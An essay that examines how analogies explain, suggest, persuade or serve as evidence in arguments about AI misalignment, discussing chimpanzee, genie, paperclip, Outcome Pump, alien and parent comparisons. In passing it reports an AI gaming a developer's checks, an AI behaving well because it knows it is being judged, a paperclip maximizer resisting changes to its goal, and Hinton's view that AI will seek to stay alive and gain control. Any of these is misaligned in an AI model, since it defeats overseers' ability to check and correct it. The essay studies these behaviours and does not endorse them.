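# What analogies do in arguments about AI risk: explaining, suggesting, persuading and proving

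## The jobs an analogy can do in an argument

An analogy is a comparison between two things that highlights ways they are alike. Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often use analogies, partly because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so nobody can examine one. Much of the worry concerns *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A blunt statement of this worry is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book uses an analogy with human evolution.

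Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, offered another comparison in May 2023 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. She suggested that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. Even if the animal is charming and its keepers guide it well, it may still tear somebody's face off as an adult.

Comparing an AI system to a chimpanzee raised in a family home can do at least five things in an argument. In *illustrative use*, it makes a claim understandable without supporting it. A listener who has never heard of misalignment learns from the chimpanzee that good behaviour doesn't guarantee shared motives. In *heuristic use*, the comparison suggests a hypothesis that researchers then have to test by other means, such as that good behaviour under supervision will not last once a system is more capable than its supervisors. It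 can also work as an *intuition pump*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a story built to draw out an intuitive judgement. Anyone who pictures the grown animal loose in the living room feels at once that the family has made a mistake. In *evidential use*, a speaker offers the record of home-raised chimpanzees as a reason to think it more probable that AI systems will turn on their makers. Finally, a *decision-guiding analogy* argues that we should act in one case as we agree we should in another. A campaigner might say that since no sensible town lets a family keep an adult chimpanzee because it has been well behaved, no government should let a company release a powerful AI on the same grounds.

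Cotra's own claim was modest. Her host, Rob Wiblin, had asked for mental models worth highlighting, and she went on to call analogies "leaky" and said the field badly needs empirical tests. But the comparison would be worded the same way whether it was meant to explain, suggest, persuade or prove. A listener has to work out the purpose from context, and the speaker may well not have settled on one.

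### What developers do when they train an AI

Wiblin guessed that people who aren't worried about AI picture a tool, such as a toaster or, more charitably, Google Maps. Cotra replied that programmers built Google Maps by thinking about what it should do and writing code to do it, and that AI developers work differently.

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start from random values, run the network on examples, and measure how badly it did with a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the direction of change that would reduce the loss, and the training program moves all the parameters a small step that way:

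$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$ for its slope at the current parameters and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Repeating this step many times is called *gradient descent*. Developers choose the examples and the loss and keep the parameters that score well, but no one writes a goal into the network. Parameters that score equally well may correspond to quite different goals.

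Cotra gave an example of why that matters. A developer asks a model for a program, and the model writes code that detects the developer's checks and passes only those. The developer notices and penalises the cheating, and it stops. The developer can't tell from the model's behaviour whether training removed the tendency to cheat or only the sort of cheating that developers catch.

### Source, target and Hesse's table

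The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of an argument from analogy. S is similar to T in certain known respects; S has a further feature Q; therefore T also has Q, or something like it. S is the *source*, the familiar case, and T is the *target*, the case we want to learn about. A known difference between them is a *disanalogy*. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true.

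Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that one lay such arguments out in two columns. The encyclopedia's example is Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 for life on other planets, here with Mars as the target:

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | revolves on its axis | revolves on its axis |
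| | is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

Hesse read the table in two directions. Horizontal relations match a fact about Earth with a fact about Mars. Vertical relations hold within a single column and concern what depends on what, such as whether having a moon has anything to do with supporting life. The facts in Reid's rows match well, but those in the Earth column have much less connection to life, since a lifeless rock can orbit and spin as well as Earth does.

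John Maynard Keynes named the contents of such a table in 1921. The accepted similarities are the positive analogy, and the accepted differences, or disanalogies, are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source for which nobody has established a counterpart in the target. It includes the hypothetical analogy, which is the one feature that the argument is meant to establish in the target.

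A chimpanzee raised by people resembles an AI in several ways. People shape both, both behave well most of the time, and both, as Cotra observes, probably share much of our understanding of everyday objects. The analogy is meant to suggest that an AI, like the chimpanzee, could attack despite a kind upbringing. The chimpanzee presumably attacks because of impulses it inherited before anyone began to raise it. Whether an AI has a counterpart to those impulses depends on which part of its training corresponds to upbringing. If all of it does, there is a serious disanalogy, because a network with random parameters has no impulses to start with. But developers train language models in stages, first to predict the next word in a great mass of text and then to give answers that people rate highly. If only the later stage corresponds to upbringing, the earlier one could have left tendencies that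 the later one merely covers over. Facts about chimpanzees can't settle which matching is right.

### Discovery, support and research programmes

The encyclopedia distinguishes three roles for analogies in science and philosophy. In the *heuristic* role, they aid discovery. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, describe a good example from molecular biology. After Watson and Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, the physicist George Gamow proposed that biologists treat the relation between DNA and proteins as a coding problem, the translation of a four-letter alphabet into one of twenty letters. His comparison led scientists to test coding schemes by computer, though it predicted nothing in particular about proteins. Lord Kelvin's comparison of atoms to vortices, from the 1860s, also captured some shared features but led to no fruitful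 research. Ratti and Zuchowski add that scientists seldom write up such failures, so the published record probably makes analogy look like a better source of ideas than it is.

An analogy has a *justificatory* role when somebody offers it in support of a conclusion, and the strength of that support varies enormously. It is strong when engineers predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which concerns structured arguments that an AI system is safe, gives a weaker example. Hospitals have safely used one diagnostic tool for two years. A new tool has the same architecture, data checks and safety features and differs only in its interface, so its developers infer that it is safe too. The inference weakens as the two systems diverge. Reid's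 argument about Mars is near the weak end of the range, and he claimed only that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose there was life there.

The third role, the *programmatic*, combines the first two over a long period. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks, so they searched the light that atoms give off for the frequency patterns of a vibrating instrument. The comparison guided their search and made certain guesses seem credible, but quantum theory eventually explained the light in an entirely different way. Other programmes end better, as when Descartes's matching of geometry with algebra gave mathematicians systematic methods for problems they had long seen as similar. The worry is that a misleading comparison can become entrenched because researchers keep producing data that fit it.

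### Two senses of "plausible"

Most arguments from analogy conclude that something is plausible, and the encyclopedia distinguishes two meanings of that word. In the sense it calls modal, a hypothesis is plausible if it has enough initial grounds to deserve investigation, and this kind of plausibility has no degrees. In the other sense, a plausible hypothesis is probable to some degree, which can in principle be expressed as a number.

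Joseph Priestley's reasoning about electricity in 1769 fits the first meaning. He knew that gravity weakens with the square of distance, and that a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it. A charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical influence inside it either, so he suggested that electrical force might follow the same law. Many other laws fit what people then knew, and the analogy was a reason to take this one seriously. Charles Darwin's reasoning about natural selection only just fits the second meaning. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what he knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he proposed to see whether it explained the facts.

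The encyclopedia recommends keeping the two meanings separate, since it is hard to translate either into the other. In practice, one can apply without the other. Suppose the chimpanzee analogy persuades the head of a laboratory that hidden bad motives in AI systems are plausible enough to look for. Looking could be sensible even at a probability of one per cent, if the search takes little effort and missing them would do serious harm. She would still not be justified in telling a minister that such motives are likely.

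An analogy doesn't need to prove much if it is only used to suggest that a question is worth investigating, as another comparison that Cotra discusses shows. Some researchers liken training to bringing up a child, who sometimes gets away with taking sweets but mostly gets caught, and grows into an honest adult. Others expect that one supervisory mistake in 10,000 could be enough to reward a deceptive model over an honest one. Cotra suggested experiments in which a model starts out less capable than its human overseers and later overtakes them. The overseers would make no mistakes at first, then one in 10,000, then one in a hundred. The results would not depend on whether training resembles bringing up a child.

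### Barnett's three purposes, and two more

The researcher Matthew Barnett, who dislikes most AI analogies, wrote in January 2024 that analogies generally serve one of three purposes. They explain a novel concept, evoke a mental picture, or supply an example in a *reference class*, the set of similar cases used to work out a *base rate* (how often something happens in those cases). The first is illustrative use and the third is evidential use. The second can be both illustration and intuition pump, because a vivid picture can make a claim clear and also make it feel true.

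Barnett thinks explanations and pictures generally make bad arguments, even when they explain well. He thinks examples from a reference class are weak until somebody has searched for all the relevant cases, because people tend to choose examples selectively. He therefore grants that the chimpanzee analogy conveys the logical possibility of misalignment, but sees no strong reason to prefer it to an analogy with a friendlier animal when judging how plausible misalignment is. A real case that shows something is possible, without showing how likely it is, is an *existence proof*, the most limited way to use an analogy as evidence.

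His list omits suggesting hypotheses, which Gamow's example covers, and making decisions. Lawyers have the most practice at deciding by analogy. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which the encyclopedia describes, the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. It did so because the manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would do harm and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. In 1941 a court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. A workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on the principle, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the courts followed the reason for the first decision, and overall resemblance counted for very little.

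Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw advice about AI from the history of nuclear weapons, and found that several of their uses of that history do not require the two technologies to be closely similar. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This can serve as a warning about AI agreements that lock in one country's lead, even if AI has little in common with nuclear technology.

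### The jobs side by side

Each job starts from different materials and has its own way of going wrong.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as success | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining (illustrative use) | A familiar source, and a claim the speaker could state without it | Understanding of the claim | The listener can restate the claim correctly without the source | The listener picks up features of the source that were no part of the claim, or mistakes the picture for support |
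| Suggesting (heuristic use) | A well-understood source, and an open question about the target | A hypothesis or a line of research | Research that teaches us something about the target, even if the hypothesis is false | Nothing anyone can test, or a programme that outlives its usefulness |
| Pumping an intuition | A story with carefully chosen details | A judgement that feels obvious | The judgement survives changes to the irrelevant details | The judgement depends on a detail that the target lacks |
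| Giving evidence (evidential use) | Facts about the source, and grounds for thinking they bear on the target | A change in the probability of a claim about the target | Someone can say why the claim is now more probable, and roughly by how much | The similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion, or a disanalogy breaks the link |
| Guiding a decision | A case in which we agree what to do, and our reason | A recommendation | The reason holds in the target too | The target differs in the very respect that justified the action |

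The same analogy can do one job well and fail at another. In Cotra's story, a chimpanzee that had lived with people for years got scared one day and killed the person who had been like its parent. She may have had a particular case in mind, but her story doesn't match the attack that drew international attention in February 2009. In that attack, Travis, a chimpanzee Sandra Herold had raised at her Connecticut home, mauled and blinded Herold's friend Charla Nash, who survived. The discrepancy hardly matters for explaining misalignment, since an invented chimpanzee would work as well. Anyone using the story as evidence would have to get the facts right, find out how many chimpanzees grew up in homes and never attacked anyone, and explain why ape behavior should tell us anything about systems trained by gradient descent.

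## Comparisons that explain: genies and paperclips

An invented chimpanzee can explain misalignment because an illustration only has to show how an abstract claim could be true. Any reasons to believe the claim is true of AI must come from elsewhere.

A *deletion test* checks whether a story is only explaining a claim. The reader restates the claim without the story and asks whether a doubter now has fewer reasons to accept it. If the claim is only harder to follow, the story was an illustration. If the case for the claim is weaker, the story was also used as evidence or as an intuition pump, and should be judged by the tests for those uses. A coherent story can give a very small reason to accept a claim by showing that it doesn't contradict itself, and the test should allow for that.

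Writers brought the sorcerer's apprentice, the monkey's paw, the genie and the paperclip factory into discussions of AI to make different points. People often treat all four as the same warning, to be careful what you wish for.

### Wiener's broom and monkey's paw

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener answered people who thought a machine must stay under its maker's control because only what people put into it can come out. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He added that machines worked so fast that an operator might not understand what one was doing until long after it had finished.

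Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice to explain this problem of speed. In the fable, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and is close to drowning when his master comes home. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the stopping charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

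The monkey's paw makes a separate point, about magic that Wiener called "literal-minded". In W. W. Jacobs's tale, a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards an official comes from the factory where his son works, to tell him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. (Wiener also lists the genie whom a fisherman frees in the *Arabian Nights*. That is an odd example, since the genie hasn't misread anything and has simply vowed to destroy the fisherman.)

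Wiener then connected the two points without using magic. He argued that if we start a machine we can't stop in time, any difference between the purpose we gave it and the purpose we really have may cause damage before we can correct it.

Wiener also gave an example without magic, so this claim doesn't depend on the stories of the broom and the paw. He thought learning machines might one day control the launch of weapons. Programmers would have to train them on war games, because fighting enough real wars of that kind to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. This example is also hypothetical, but its reasoning is about how people would have to train such a machine, so a reader can check it without assuming any magic.

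### Bostrom's paperclips

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that a superintelligence, a machine whose general intellectual abilities far exceed ours, need not have humanlike motives. As an example, he imagined one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Later he considered how developers might fail to give a superintelligence the "supergoal of philanthropy". They might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or they might mean well but make a mistake in designing its goals. In the second case, it could turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

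Paperclips make a good example because people don't care much about them. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry by several authors, explains that such a goal is very unlikely to be implemented and has little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example illustrates the claim that an extremely capable machine could still have a final goal that people would find worthless, and could destroy us without malice while pursuing it.

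In Bostrom's paperclip example, nobody asks the machine for paperclips. The programmers designed its goal, and the machine understands that goal perfectly, so any mistake was in their design. Some readers misread the example as a forecast about manufacturing, and it is even more tempting to misread it as a story about a machine that takes a request too literally. Even a fair summary can blur where the goal came from. *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, a press article in Innovation Toronto, describes an AI that "decides" to amass paperclips, as if it had picked the goal for itself.

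Removing the paperclip example doesn't weaken the argument, because the example never gave it much support. The story shows that one can describe a highly intelligent machine with a pointless goal without contradiction. The claim that intelligence and final goals really can vary independently, known as the *orthogonality thesis*, needs a separate argument. Believing that developers are likely to produce such a machine requires knowing how training shapes goals, and the story contains no information about that.

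### Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay of November 2007, asks the reader to imagine a device with a tiny time machine inside. This "Outcome Pump" has no mind. It resets time, with a probability that the user sets for each outcome, and keeps doing so until some outcome escapes a reset. Suppose $P(x)$ is the ordinary probability of outcome $x$, and $r(x)$ is the probability that the device resets time when $x$ happens. The probability that $x$ is the outcome that finally stands is then

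$$P'(x) = \frac{P(x)\,(1-r(x))}{\sum_y P(y)\,(1-r(y))}$$

Yudkowsky gives the example of a fair coin with a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, which makes the odds 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

The user's mother is in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in. The device doesn't accept English, so the user shows it her photograph and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

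The user wanted her out of the building, but also alive, unburned and not traumatised. Most people would let the family dog die to save her, but would still rather the dog lived. Each patch to the wish blocks one route to disaster and leaves the others open. Yudkowsky compares this to programming arithmetic by entering one sum after another. The shortest complete description of all the judgements a person would make has a finite length, called their *Kolmogorov complexity*. He thinks this length is large, and concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He is claiming that what people want has so many parts that no short description of it is safe to give to a process that searches hard for ways to satisfy the description.

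Most of the case for this doesn't depend on the burning building. Readers can confirm the point about the dog by asking themselves what they would prefer. Yudkowsky also gives a real example of people overlooking solutions they found repugnant. Some early biologists expected that selection for small subpopulations would make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, especially of immature females. This is evidence, though from only one case, that a selection process can find solutions that the people studying it never considered.

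The story builds in an assumption about how hard the device searches. The formula favors likely outcomes, because $P(x)$ multiplies everything else. If the user had given every place outside the building the same low reset probability, the device would mostly have kept the most likely ways for the mother to get out, which presumably don't include an exploding gas main. The device produces the explosion because the reset probability keeps falling with distance, steeply enough to make up for how rarely gas mains explode.

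The second assumption in the device's design is that it ranks only outcomes, not the methods used to reach them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that motivations to reject options for rogue behaviour matter most. These apply to actions rather than to long-term results, and they need not closely resemble human motives. If developers can instil them reliably, an AI could be safe without having an entire human morality. The Outcome Pump can't represent this possibility, so the story gives no reason to dismiss it.

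### Would a superintelligence misread a request?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long found such stories unconvincing. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would not cause havoc through basic misunderstandings, because working out what a speaker means from context is part of intelligence. He also doubted that people able to build such a machine would be careless enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

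Pinker's point about misunderstanding refutes one reading of the genie stories, in which the AI tries to do what we mean but interprets our words too narrowly. If that were the problem, more intelligence would fix it, and a superintelligence should be the safest genie of all. But the point doesn't apply to Bostrom's machine, which hasn't misunderstood a request, or to the Outcome Pump, which doesn't understand anything. It applies more to Wiener, who did compare machines to literal-minded magic. A machine that understands what its owner means would solve much of the communication problem that worried him, although the owner would still want to be able to stop it.

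The usual reply is that understanding a wish differs from caring about it. A swindler often understands exactly what his victim wants. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied this idea to AI in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He imagined programmers writing an objective into an early version of a system, before either they or the system fully understood human values. The system later comes to understand what they meant, but it still acts on what they wrote. Adding an instruction to become friendly once it is clever enough wouldn't solve the problem, because the programmers would have to write that instruction in code too. Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this genie does care a great deal about the objective it was given, though not about what the programmers intended.

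MIRI's 2017 technical agenda used contraception to make the same distinction. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. Here the example only explains how someone can know a purpose without adopting it.

The reply shows only that understanding us doesn't guarantee that a system will care about what we want. It doesn't answer Pinker's point about testing. Also, in Bensinger's version programmers write the objective by hand, whereas developers of language models reward answers that people rate highly. Whether that makes a model care about what people want is a question about training, and the genie comparison can't settle it.

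### The dispute over what the stories claimed

Barnett placed the problem MIRI called *value identification* between understanding human values and caring about them. To solve it, developers need an explicit function they can use to judge how good or bad any outcome is. A system that merely understands human values doesn't provide one, because it might lie or stay silent.

Barnett thought that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, was well on the way to providing such a function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. He expected later models to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and concluded that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment easier than they once had. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he repeatedly denied that MIRI had ever expected AI to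 be unable to understand those values.

Barnett quoted Soares to show that MIRI had thought value identification was hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he used Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first problem he identified was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Wiener had used the same fable to explain a problem of speed.

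Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that getting anything at all into an AI's preferences is difficult and unreliable, and that the complexity of human wishes makes it more so, because much more has to go in. Barnett answered that he had never said Yudkowsky thought such prediction would be hard.

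One commenter then gave a summary of the disagreement that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. If human values are complex, they are a small target that developers are unlikely to hit by chance. But with GPT-4 available, a programmer could write very short code that asks it what is good. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others replied that a person on the phone would be slower and less clever than the superintelligence and would lack context, whereas a language model built into the system needn't have these limitations. That reply is a good answer about the quality of the advice, but it leaves open how developers would make the system act on the advice, which Yudkowsky considers the hard part.

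In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his 2007 essay. He denied that the essay argued a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict human values, and he pointed out that its central example isn't literally about an AI. He wrote that the essay is about the complexity of what one must get an AI to want. One reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI.

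The original essay supports Yudkowsky and Barnett on different points. Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't predict a failure of understanding, since the device has no mind and accepts no English. MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2011 post that reintroduced the essay, quoted a summary in which a powerful being must "share your entire decision criterion", which takes more than knowing it. But Barnett is right that difficulty in specifying values was part of the message. Yudkowsky tells the user that "You failed to ask for what you really wanted", and the user's patches fail because they are incomplete descriptions. Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), a video adaptation released eight days before Barnett's post, presented the lesson as the difficulty of specifying our values to a powerful optimiser.

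Language models are therefore evidence against some of what people took from these stories. They make it much less plausible that developers would have to write out human preferences by hand, one correction at a time, and they don't much resemble an AI that follows an English sentence to a ridiculous extreme. They aren't evidence against Bostrom's claim that a capable machine could have a worthless goal. They also don't show that a model's judgement would be reliable on the strange outcomes that a very powerful search would find, since an ordinary person's judgement might not be reliable there either.

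The commenter Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI on the history, granted that current models do care about our preferences but doubted that more powerful systems would care robustly. Users can often *jailbreak* a model, which means getting it to ignore its safeguards by wording a request cleverly. Kovarik would become more optimistic if, for example, developers could prevent this without adding separate filters to check the model's inputs and outputs.

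## Comparisons that pump intuitions: aliens, children and wild animals

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, said that working out how future AI will behave is a bit like working out how octopuses think before any exist, when you can only study sea snails. This comparison shows a listener why the problem is hard, but gives them no opinion on whether octopuses are dangerous. Cotra's story of the lion cub or baby chimpanzee illustrates a problem too, but it also leads the listener to judge the family, which makes it an intuition pump as well.

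The deletion test shows how the two analogies differ. Wiblin's point would be duller without the octopuses but just as convincing, whereas the claim that a well-behaved AI might turn on its makers would be much less convincing without the chimpanzee, though still easy to understand.

### Dennett's knobs

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 to criticise a thought experiment by another philosopher, John Searle. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside think his answers come from a Chinese speaker. Since the man still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Dennett thought the story made this conclusion convincing without justifying it. Intuition pumps are "not arguments, they're stories", he said in Brockman's *Chapter 10 "INTUITION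 PUMPS"* (1996). He still thought they were fine if people used them correctly, counted Plato's cave among them, and liked to make his own.

Dennett took his way of checking an intuition pump from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who advised readers to "turn all the knobs", meaning to vary each detail and see whether the verdict changes. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on Dennett's method, lists five knobs that the two men found on Searle's Chinese room: what the system is made of, how accurately it computes, how big it is, what sort of being is inside, and how fast that being works. If changing an apparently irrelevant detail changes the verdict, that detail was probably producing it.

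Dennett and Searle argued about the size knob in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a man plus "bits of paper" might understand Chinese when the man alone doesn't. Dennett suggested picturing the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff, a system that might well have powers its parts lack. Searle answered that size was irrelevant, because even a system as big as the library has no way of attaching meaning to the symbols. He then turned a different knob, arguing that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese if he memorised all the rules and worked outdoors. Turning a knob can reveal which detail an intuition depends on, but people may still disagree about whether that detail matters.

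Even a verdict that survives every change needs checking. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, explain that Dennett gave intuitions no special authority. He thought they mostly reflected everyday ways of talking, which are often scientifically uninformed, and that philosophers should revise them in light of scientific findings. People's intuitions about raising animals come from living with animals or watching films about them, and there is no obvious reason why those intuitions should be accurate about neural networks.

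### Replacing the chimpanzee

Barnett's friendlier animal was a golden retriever. He called it "equally valid" and suspected that Cotra had passed it over because it would have undermined her thesis. A retriever raised with the same affection grows up to be a gentle pet. The family doesn't fully understand the retriever's nonhuman mind either, so raising a mind like that can't be enough to make the chimpanzee frightening.

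Replacing a chimpanzee with a retriever changes several things at once, however. The dog is weaker, it inherits a gentler temperament, and people have bred its ancestors for many generations. Other animals help separate these features. A draught horse can kill its owner with one kick, yet people who keep horses don't generally consider themselves reckless, so strength alone doesn't explain the alarm. Nobody has bred wild hedgehogs to live with people, but a family that raised one would be in no danger. The alarm seems to require both great strength and inherited impulses that nobody has bred to suit human company.

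Children are a more awkward case. They grow up to be as strong as their parents, and nobody has bred them for docility, but they inherit dispositions much like those of the people raising them. Parents can therefore guess fairly well what a child will become, and most children do not grow up to be murderous.

| Raised at home | Likely verdict | What drives the verdict | Is AI known to have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
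| Lion cub or chimpanzee | A terrible mistake | Great strength, plus inherited impulses that upbringing doesn't remove | The worry assumes the strength, for future systems. Whether training leaves comparable impulses is unknown |
| Wild hedgehog | Harmless | Weakness | No, if future systems are as capable as the worry assumes |
| Draught horse | Safe with care | Generations of breeding for work with people | Developers do select for useful behaviour. How far this shapes motives is unknown |
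| Golden retriever | Safe | Generations of breeding for a friendly temperament | Developers do select for friendly behaviour, with the same uncertainty about motives |
| Human child | Usually turns out well | Inherited dispositions like the parents' own | Language models learn from human writing. Whether they acquire human dispositions that way is unknown |

Cotra said that producing an AI feels "much more like breeding or raising" than like writing Google Maps. Breeding and raising differ, because raising a chimpanzee doesn't change the impulses it inherited, whereas breeding dogs changed what they inherit. Gradient descent is like breeding in that it alters the system's own dispositions, so a retriever should be at least as good a comparison as a chimpanzee.

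The retriever comparison is less reassuring because it leaves out the risk that an AI system could behave well to influence its selection. Breeders and AI developers both select mainly on behaviour they can observe. This rarely matters with dogs, because no puppy behaves well in order to influence a breeder's decision. But Cotra says that developers are giving AI systems incentives to understand their own situation, and a system that understood it well enough could behave nicely because it knew that people were judging it. Much of Cotra's worry depends on this ability, which neither the chimpanzee nor the retriever has, so the most vivid parts of her story don't illustrate it.

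One reader of Barnett's post defended the chimpanzee comparison as a corrective. He argued that many people think of AI systems as children who will become moral if we treat them well, and that the chimpanzee comparison shows that appearances can deceive. Barnett agreed that they can, but saw no particularly strong reason to think that they do in this case. The comparison can reasonably weaken someone's confidence that kindness will be enough, but it shouldn't make them confident that it won't be, because the retriever comparison prompts the opposite intuition about equally well. According to *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, Dennett thought that when two stories prompt opposite intuitions equally well, neither should serve as an argument.

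### Superior aliens

According to Time, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has imagined aliens who email ahead to warn of their arrival, to make a point about preparing. He has also said that AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever. Most readers will find the invitation a dreadful idea, and several words in it could cause that reaction.

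The analogy persuades largely because of the word "slaves". Enslaved people had lives and wishes of their own before anyone captured them, so readers expect a revolt. If the aliens are volunteers who love the work, that expectation fades, though a very powerful volunteer could still do harm by accident. An AI system has no life before training to miss. It might acquire aims during training that conflict with serving us, but calling the aliens slaves assumes that it will, which is the question at issue.

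The word "superior" is easier to justify. If the aliens were no cleverer than sheep, we would feel guilty about enslaving them but not afraid of them. Here the story matches the AI case, since people who worry about AI worry about systems more capable than we are. This makes the fear relevant to such systems, though it doesn't show that anyone will build them.

The aliens' strangeness probably also frightens readers, but it isn't part of Cotra's argument. If the aliens had grown up on Earth reading our books, most people would presumably fear them less, yet Cotra's verdict should hardly change. She expects capable AI systems to share most of our concepts, even more than aliens would, because developers train them on our words. She worries that these systems could have alien goals.

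Real aliens would also arrive fully formed, whereas developers choose what an AI system learns from and can read and change all of its parameters, even if they understand few of them. The alien analogy omits this, so it is a poor guide to how much control people have over AI systems.

Wiblin's version is more neutral, with a civilisation announcing that it will visit in 10, 20 or 30 years but not stating its motives. One of Barnett's commenters thought this vagueness made aliens a safer comparison than today's language models. He argued that friendly aliens are as easy to imagine as hostile ones, so nobody comes away with a specific and mistaken model, whereas people who reason from current systems may assume that current patterns will hold. Barnett replied that the word "alien" often does evoke something specific, including the Hollywood species bent on extermination, but admitted that he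 couldn't prove what goes on in people's minds. Neither had evidence about readers, though it would be easy to get some by asking one group about aliens with unknown motives and another about visitors with unknown motives.

Sometimes changing a single word in an analogy changes the intuition it produces. The journalist Ezra Klein has compared AI developers to people casting spells to summon creatures through a portal. As Wiblin summarises it, they know only that the creature can do the task they trained it for. An employer who hires a stranger on the strength of a work test knows little more than that, but few employers find this alarming.

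### Children, and a mother

People use comparisons with children to reassure and to alarm, depending on who plays the child. Casting AI as the child is reassuring because it makes humans the wiser party, with years to correct the child's mistakes. Cotra has cast humanity as a young child who must choose which of several very smart adults will manage the child's life. This comparison is alarming because the child can't tell a trustworthy adult from one who is pretending to be trustworthy. It is less alarming if the child can watch the candidates when they think they are alone, or consult an adult who has nothing to gain. Whether developers can do anything similar with AI is an open technical question.

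Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics and did much to develop neural networks, also makes humanity the child, but he means it as a hope. In a talk at the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he said he expected intelligent AI systems to quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). He thought that trying to dominate them would therefore fail, and that developers should make them care about us instead. He called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. In December he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months.

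A mother is "controlled" by her baby only in a limited sense. The baby has a powerful claim on her attention and can get her out of bed at three in the morning by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. If people were in the same position with AI, they might be safe and well looked after while deciding very little. Hinton seems to accept something like this. On one of his slides, which BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our* mother reproduced in part, he hoped for AI that wants people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". Mothers also usually expect their babies to grow up and take charge of their own lives, and it isn't clear what would correspond to that in the case of people and AI.

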